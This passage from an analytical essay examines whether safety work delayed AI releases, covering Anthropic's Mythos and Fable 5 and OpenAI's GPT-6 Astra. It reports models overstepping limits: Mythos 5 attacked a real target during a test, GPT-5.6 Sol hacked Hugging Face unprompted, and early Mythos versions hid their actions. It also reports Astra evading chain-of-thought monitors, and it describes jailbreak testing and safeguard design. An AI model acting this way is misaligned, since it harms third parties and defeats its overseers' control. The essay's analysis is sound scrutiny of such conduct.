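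He works for Anthropic and was defending a policy he had helped write, so he is not a neutral source. But he also admits he doubts whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort, which makes his claim that the pledge caused that effort more credible.

Competition can strengthen a forcing effect. Suppose the safeguards will be ready 60 days after the model, and each day of waiting costs the developer $2 million in lost sales. If the developer intends to wait, an extra team that finishes the safeguards 60 days sooner is worth up to $120 million. If stronger competition doubles the daily loss, the same team is worth up to $240 million. If the developer would release the model anyway, the team saves it no sales. So competition gives a company that means to keep its promise more reason to pay for safety work, but it also makes breaking the promise more tempting.

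Outsiders can therefore learn little from an on-time launch about whether safety work affects timing. If Anthropic would have waited for its classifiers, the research that finished them in time prevented a delay, and Dai's argument applied even though the launch was on time. If the company would have launched regardless, the research made the model safer but didn't change the launch date.

The policy also let Anthropic launch with cruder interim safeguards if the full ones were late, provided they gave the same level of assurance. For example, it could have blocked answers on sensitive subjects or passed those questions to a weaker model. The product would have launched on the same date but been clumsier to use. In that case, the main benefit of better classifiers was that they blocked fewer harmless questions.

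Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4. The company no longer had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, against theft by employees who had standing access to them or could request it. Anthropic argued that such a theft would add little to the danger from amateurs, because large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through stolen weights. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the old standard would have delayed the launch.

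### Where the forcing effect failed

Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It helped Anthropic build a stronger security team, but it concentrated much of the work on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's network. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard set a modest, achievable goal or a more ambitious one that Karnofsky thinks was not reasonably achievable.

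The higher levels were a bigger problem. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. Staff generally understood the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its models against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level on its security scale "currently not possible" for any company to reach.

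In the example above, extra spending could remove a 60-day wait. If no amount of spending could reduce the wait below two years, keeping the pledge would cost about $1.5 billion at the same daily loss. A company in that position has little reason to develop its safeguards quickly and a strong reason to decide that its model has not crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund describe this incentive as one of Anthropic's justifications for the change. Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best with an ambitious but achievable target.

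His conclusion doesn't address what may be the riskiest case, in which a company builds a very dangerous model before the safeguards it needs are achievable. Nobody can guarantee that this won't happen. If a company commits only to safeguards it can finish in time, its safety targets will never delay a release, however inadequate those safeguards are.

### The argument from collective action

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that the danger to the world comes from all developers' models together. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In that case, the careful company would also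 lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

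In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition, including that governments had moved slowly and that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. A company that cannot show its model is dangerous will struggle to persuade competitors or governments to slow down with it.

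The argument depends on how rivals would react to a pause. Karnofsky expected some companies close behind the frontier to treat it as an opportunity. He thought a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money. He also thought the leader of a race is in a better position to propose a truce than a company that has fallen behind. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint led the other two to slow down. But Gan's labs were equally careful, whereas Anthropic believes it is safer than some of its rivals. All of these are predictions, since no frontier developer had tried a long pause on its own.

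Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So by its own account, no launch had yet forced it to choose between pausing alone and going ahead with a dangerous model. Karnofsky likewise denied that a sudden rise in danger had prompted the change, and said he had wanted it much sooner.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had removed explicit references to pausing, but the promise still applies in some situations involving "highly capable" models. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, describes these situations. A model qualifies as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

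| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell |
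| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead allows a delay as long as that lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Its promise to match careful competitors is closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The policy therefore allows for the objection from competition, because Anthropic promises to wait only when waiting is unlikely to make it lose the race.

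Both promises are hard to trigger. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and it admits it will often lack this information. In July it also clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

Anthropic may still wait, though it no longer promises to. On 2 April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and that month it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. By version 3.4 it had gone further, saying it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even outside the situations in Appendix A. It also remains unconditionally committed to its existing ASL-3 protections.

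### Broken promise or honest correction

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He still thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. Another critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that a large voluntary pause had never been a main goal, and that he wished the original policy had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment. But the 2023 text stated that commitment plainly, so readers had good reason to believe it.

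Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he found the change understandable, but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Thresholds matter for release dates because they force a company to decide at a particular time whether to wait. Anthropic now promises instead to report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

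Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would pause. They preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep, and valued the new reports even though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They also worried that companies that had copied the original policy would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

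The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in July 2026 that four companies had weakened their commitments to pause. This does not show that Anthropic led the way, because OpenAI had written its clause about rivals ten months before version 3.0, and all of these companies faced similar competition and a US government with little interest in new safety rules.

These changes are good evidence of what companies expect to do under pressure. Anthropic had good reason to keep a popular promise if doing so had no downside, so dropping it suggests that its leaders foresaw a conflict between safeguards and speed. Karnofsky acknowledged that companies were not planning to take the most demanding precautions alone, whatever their policies said. This is strong evidence against the halt assumption for future models whose safeguards would take years.

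The policy change is much weaker evidence about any past release. Anthropic released Opus 4 while the old pledge was in force, and the new policy doesn't show what the company would have done in May 2025 if its classifiers had failed. A company that expects to refuse a two-year delay could also still accept a two-month one. The change therefore fits the short-delay and selective versions of the objection at least as well as the fixed-date version.

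### A delay without a pledge

Public goals still seem to put some pressure on Anthropic to complete safety work. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals. One was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline. This is modest evidence, since Anthropic chose a goal it was already moderately confident of reaching. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that another goal is a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

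On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced a delay that no published threshold had triggered. Dario Amodei said the company had pushed back training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and make their weights harder to steal (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company could extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new models.

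The two descriptions have different consequences for the launch. If Anthropic starts training six weeks late, every later step probably slips too, although it could make up some of the time. If it has a finished model and is postponing only the release, it can keep using the model in its own work. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Under the simple rule, this makes the model ready later and the safeguards ready sooner, so the counterfactual delay may be longer than the announced six weeks.

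*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down without stopping. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors punish every delay.

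## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026, and its public successor

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days later and credited new safeguards for the release. Because the company explained why it waited and why it stopped waiting, the case tests Wei Dai's halt assumption more directly than the launches of GPT-4o or Grok 4.

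### From internal use to public release

Anthropic saw early in training that Claude Mythos Preview would probably be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment to make sure it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this as the first review of its kind at the company. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, the day the weaker scaling policy took effect.

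Outsiders learned of the model by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that a data leak had exposed a draft announcement. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and said it was "being deliberate about how we release it".

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, even though that operating system is known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to fix as many flaws as they could before attackers got comparable tools.

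Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to offer models of that class eventually, but said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous model from its Opus line.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 0 |
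| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected defenders only | 42 |
| 30 April | British government testers have rated GPT-5.5, already on general sale, as comparable at hacking | 65 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted users | 105 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two "configurations" of one new model, with different safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). A US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw both on 12 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

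### What the safeguards did, and what they cost

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When they detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one.

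Vetted defenders use Mythos 5, which has the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected biologists the model with its hacking safeguards but without its biology and chemistry ones.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

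Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. Another outside partner sent individual requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them widely, and did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable.

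Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The interruptions mostly affected people in certain fields, since Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days to look for attacks. After the June withdrawal, the company added a classifier that blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

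### Whether the safeguards ended the wait

Anthropic says its safeguards influenced when it released the successor to the public. At the launch, it described them as "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

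A company about to sell a model it has called dangerous would probably say this in any case, so Anthropic's staffing decisions are better evidence. In the month before the launch, it moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards were unfinished in early May and that the company was hurrying to finish them. It may have hurried because only the safeguards were holding up the launch, or because it had already chosen a date for other reasons.

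The best evidence comes from comparing the two versions released on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and price, and differ mainly in their safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Anthropic still limited Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards, to vetted organisations. Anthropic therefore probably would not have released a model of this class to everyone that day without those safeguards.

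This case supports Dai's premise. Anthropic's leaders understood a problem and held back a valuable product because of it, although the company said its scaling policy did not require the restriction. They released a successor once they thought they had dealt with the problem, so research that finished the classifiers sooner could have brought that release forward.

Anthropic also saved time by accepting less precise safeguards. It said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too much. In an invented example, a developer insists on catching 99% of dangerous requests. In April, its classifier can do this only by blocking 30% of harmless requests. That share falls to 5% by June and 1% by December. The developer could launch in any of these months with the same protection, depending on how much it is willing to inconvenience customers. Competition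 can push it towards an earlier date without making the model easier to misuse.

Anthropic could send most biology questions to the weaker model. It could not do the same with all programming requests, because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from its skill with code, which many customers would pay for. The classifiers had to separate hacking from ordinary programming well enough to leave a useful product.

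### The shortage of computing power

Serving costs and limited server capacity are another possible explanation for withholding the model. In the leaked draft, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores*. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its services had become less reliable because its servers could not keep up with demand.

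The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI, in a note to investors, cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that limited computing power may have influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. The note promoted OpenAI's own larger supply of computing power, so it adds little evidence. Anthropic's unpublished draft is more convincing, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem there.

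The shortage eased before Fable 5 came out. In May Anthropic agreed to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which would give it more than 300 megawatts of new capacity within the month. Prices also fell. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent and $125 per million they received, once they had used up their free credits. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Prices are not the same as running costs, but a 60% cut suggests that the new model was considerably cheaper to run.

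A shortage of servers does not explain who got access to Mythos Preview in April. A company short of capacity can raise its prices, limit each customer's use or serve whoever applies first. Anthropic instead selected organisations that protect important software and restricted them to security work. It also released Fable 5 despite still being short of capacity in June, when it warned subscribers that it would remove the model from their plans after two weeks and charge them by use.

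Cost and safety probably both held back a release in April, so it is hard to calculate how much of the delay safety caused. Under the simple rule for release dates, a model that is too expensive to serve is not yet ready. If Anthropic had a model that was cheap enough to serve on 20 May, safety accounts for the last 20 of the 63 days. If it had one only on 9 June, the safeguards were necessary for the release but did not delay it. The 63 days are the time between two announcements, and Anthropic has not said when it finished training the new model, so the delay that safety caused may be much shorter.

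### A short lead, publicity and a share offering

Anthropic might have waited because it was far enough ahead to lose little by waiting. Any such lead in hacking was short. By 30 April AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average scores on AISI's expert-level tasks.

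| Model | Expert-level tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap between the top two is too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

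Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for 40 days after testers found OpenAI's product comparable. This counts against the fixed-date version of the objection. It also makes the wait look less useful, since an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards already had a similar tool. Anthropic's old policy would have let it argue that its own model added little to the danger, but the company kept working on its classifiers.

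Anthropic may still have been ahead in other kinds of work. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* argues that Mythos and Fable 5 put it clearly ahead, by a surprising margin. If so, it stood to lose fewer customers by waiting. But a lead only makes waiting easier, and a company with the best model would normally want to sell it unless it was worried about misuse. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model makes a similar choice when it gives up some of its lead for safety.

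*Behold Mythos!* mentions others who suspected a publicity stunt to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology, though the article defends splitting the model into two versions. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". AISI's results also show that the model's hacking skills were real. The restriction attracted attention, but a public launch would have done so too, and would have brought in many more paying customers.

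Anthropic's planned share offering came too late to explain much about the decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Nolan reported that the company had confidentially filed for it just over a week before Fable 5's launch. The offering could have been a reason to hurry in June, because higher sales would appeal to investors, but it was also a reason for care, since a serious cyberattack using Fable 5 would have put them off. Nobody has produced evidence that it changed the launch date in either direction.

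### The problems that did not delay the release

In April, Anthropic also described dangers besides hacking. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every available measure, but reported rare cases in which the model had taken reckless steps to finish a task. Some early versions had apparently tried to hide what they had done. The company warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems, and called it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading towards superhuman AI without stronger protections across the industry.

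Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also found oversights that might have led it to underestimate its models' abilities. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic attributed the decision to withhold Mythos Preview largely to the model's hacking skills, and did not indicate that these other concerns alone would have stopped a release. By June it had found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, but it had not announced a solution to the wider problem.

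This is close to what Dai feared. Anthropic released the product once it had dealt with the danger that any executive or minister could understand, while a deeper problem remained unsolved. But Anthropic had described the deeper problem publicly, so it was at least partly legible. The problem still did not delay the launch, which is what the selective version of the objection predicts.

Alignment researchers probably also lost less time to the earlier public release than Dai's argument suggests, because Mythos Preview had been in use inside Anthropic since February and could have acted recklessly there.

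### Model 2 and use inside the company

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 105 days by the time the public got a model of its class. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage describing this use as quite broad, often with more access and less frequent checks than earlier models had. Withholding the model protected the public from its misuse but did little to limit what it might do inside Anthropic.

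A later model has no public release date. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 covering the period up to 15 July, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In it, the company disclosed two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

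Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for programming, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. They noticed an improvement on many tasks, though a smaller one than between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell.

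That explanation is plausible, and it means Model 2 is not an example of a safety delay. A company may choose not to release a model because the next one will be better or cheaper to run. But anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by its public releases would not have known about its most capable model for at least a month.

Public release dates can also give a false impression of how fast AI is advancing, because a model in internal use can help build its successor. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and internal systems, and that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If a model made research 25% faster, a company using it internally for 105 days would do about 131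 days' worth of research, putting its next model about 26 days further along even if it withheld the first from customers.

The 24-hour review in February was the relevant safety delay for dangers that can begin inside the company, such as a model committing sabotage or a few people gaining too much power by controlling it. By comparison, 63 days passed between the announcement and Fable 5.

Hidden progress also makes restraint harder for competitors, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the August report came out, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone kept going internally while others slowed down, it would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first. This is speculation, but a competitor's leaders could easily think the same.

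### Misconduct in the July tests

In July 2026, AISI found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a routine evaluation of its hacking skills and acted against a real target outside the test. AISI said no harm had resulted. It published an incident report and, on 1 October, described changes to its test security. Mythos 5 was tested with its hacking safeguards off, so the incident is better evidence about the version for vetted users than about Fable 5, whose classifiers would probably have blocked much of the same activity.

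Anthropic also assessed other incidents during hacking tests and reported that Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers changed the record to make the evidence more obvious, the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the conduct misaligned but narrow, because its models were always trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

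These findings do not seem to have changed any release date. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already out, and Anthropic has not publicly said that the July tests delayed a later model. In August it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but it announced no general slowdown. According to Amodei, no safety incident prompted the postponement in November.

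On 6 October, after the tests, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three tiers, with fewer blocks on hacking requests and access to its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1. It may have privately delayed the expansion while it studied the incidents, or improved the newer models enough to feel safe going ahead, but it has not said that either affected the date.

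## GPT-6 Astra, slowed in August 2026 and released in September

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, over its skill at breaking into computers, the same danger that had led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was acting on a published threshold. It delayed some of its training as well as the release. The model's reasoning had also become harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had not solved when it launched Astra.

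### The Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a dangerous capability can reach one of two levels, High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

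OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same requirement applies during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are necessary, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

Fortune (2026) described this as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches the threshold. The wording is somewhat weaker, since a company whose safeguards were already good enough could continue developing. The framework also doesn't put a number on how much risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, said it was very unclear how much assurance would suffice. It also said the Critical threshold for hacking sounded extremely high, but a model reached that threshold within a year and a half.

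### From the Hugging Face incident to the launch

The first of the slowdown's two causes did not involve Astra. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face on their own during an internal test, according to MacRumors (2026). They had been working on very hard tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

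The second cause was OpenAI's conclusion on 6 August, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI still intended to make the model generally available. He did not think keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was a good strategy (Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026)).

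On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune reported that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

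When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, it had already rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Part of the evidence for the rating came from a test on a widely used browser. Astra took 29 hours, without expert guidance, to find new flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. Experts then noticed that the tested copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version.

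Irregular, an outside security company, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this result to argue for a High rating, which would have spared it the extra requirements during development. It chose the stricter rating, so competition does not seem to have lowered the rating.

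The release began two days later. OpenAI planned to start with a limited set of organisations and add paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Only a small group of testers still had access to the most advanced hacking capabilities.

| Date in 2026 | Training and internal work | Release |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops many research runs after the Hugging Face incident | No date announced |
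| 7 August | It pauses Astra work that does not meet the new security requirements | It says more testing must come first |
| 18 August | The two-week pause is over, but the largest planned run is on hold | Still no date |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run | Still no date |
| 1 September | It is still holding back some small experimental runs | It promises a release "soon" |
| 3 September | Some limits on internal use remain | The first organisations get Astra |

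### What OpenAI built, and its evidence

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers: criminals could use Astra to hack, and Astra could hack someone without being asked.

To keep criminals from misusing Astra, OpenAI relied partly on training it to refuse. On a set of jailbreaks designed to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI used automated attackers that had learned to break earlier models. But Astra had not simply memorised the test, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in its training.

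These figures also don't measure what the slowdown achieved, because they compare two models rather than Astra before and after August, and OpenAI has not said when it did the refusal training. It attributed some other improvements, in how reliably Astra keeps to its instructions, to long-running work that began with the data for the first stage of training. It had also been strengthening its hacking safeguards with each launch since February and had introduced some of Astra's classifiers with GPT-5.6. Without that earlier work, OpenAI would have had more to do in August, and either the wait would have been longer or the safeguards worse.

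If the model did not refuse a request, classifiers could still block its answer, and OpenAI applied a stricter refusal policy to accounts that looked risky. Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks and reported none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them before launch.

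To guard against a model acting without permission, OpenAI had to change its internal practices as well as the product. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every training run and test in which a model used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each token, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The most urgent alerts go to staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

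OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely. The monitoring continues after the pause ends and can delay later models without anyone announcing a delay. Suppose a training run takes 60 days and half of its computing power is used for the model's attempts at tasks, which is the part that needs monitoring. If the developer has no spare chips, monitoring adds 10% to the total and the run takes 66 days. Research that halved the computing power needed for monitoring would shorten the run by three days. Dai's effect applies here too, even though no executive is deciding whether to wait.

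OpenAI also wanted evidence that Astra would not repeat what had happened at Hugging Face. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second target in the surrounding system, where a model could cheat by breaking in. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, attacked the planted target in more than half of the trials. Astra never attacked it, but the test covered only two planted services in one unusual setting.

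### How long safety delayed the model

The 27 days between the first announcement and the launch don't measure how much later the model launched than it otherwise would have, because OpenAI had never announced an earlier date and was still developing and testing the model on 7 August. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release", which suggests it had some schedule in mind. OpenAI later confirmed it had delayed parts of both "development and release".

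The answer depends on two unknown numbers. One is n, the days of ordinary work that Astra still needed on 7 August. The other is p, the days it had already lost by then because of the Hugging Face incident. The delay is then

(27 − n) + p

OpenAI has not published the dates of the two-week pause, which affected some of Astra's training. If the pause fell before 7 August and delayed the whole model, p is 14. If it came later, or Astra's developers could do other useful work in the meantime, p is close to zero.

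| Ordinary work left on 7 August | Delay if Astra had lost no time by then | Delay if it had lost two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 days | 34 days |
| 14 days | 13 days | 27 days |
| 21 days | 6 days | 20 days |
| 27 days | None | 14 days |

Earlier launches give some idea of n. OpenAI gave METR three weeks with GPT-5 and one week with GPT-4.5. If Astra needed two or three more weeks of ordinary work, safety delayed it by roughly one to four weeks, counting both causes together. The finding about Astra's hacking skill accounts for one or two of those weeks, and the Hugging Face incident accounts for the rest, if the incident delayed the release at all.

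A delay of this length fits the short-delay version of the objection from competition, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI would have been willing to wait. The company stopped waiting when it judged its safeguards sufficient. If they had failed their tests on 1 September, it might have waited until Christmas or released the model a week later, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The record does suggest that OpenAI had not yet reached the longest delay it would tolerate. If so, finishing the safeguards a week sooner would probably have brought the launch forward, as Dai argues.

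OpenAI put the large training run on hold for longer than two weeks, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold could not have delayed the September launch. It may have delayed a successor, unless the company made up the time elsewhere.

A delay to training matters more than a delay to release for dangers that arise inside the company, as they could have during Anthropic's months of internal use of Mythos Preview. OpenAI stopped some of the work in which a model could do damage inside the company, and it moved safety and alignment projects to its new secure systems before other research. This gave safety researchers extra time and a small head start. The pause was only partial, since OpenAI continued with smaller runs.

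### What was still unsolved at launch

Before a reasoning model acts or answers, it writes out its thinking in a chain of thought, which developers have other models read for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that this monitoring worked substantially less well for Astra. The model's chain of thought was less likely to reveal misconduct, and Astra sometimes avoided detection when researchers instructed it to.

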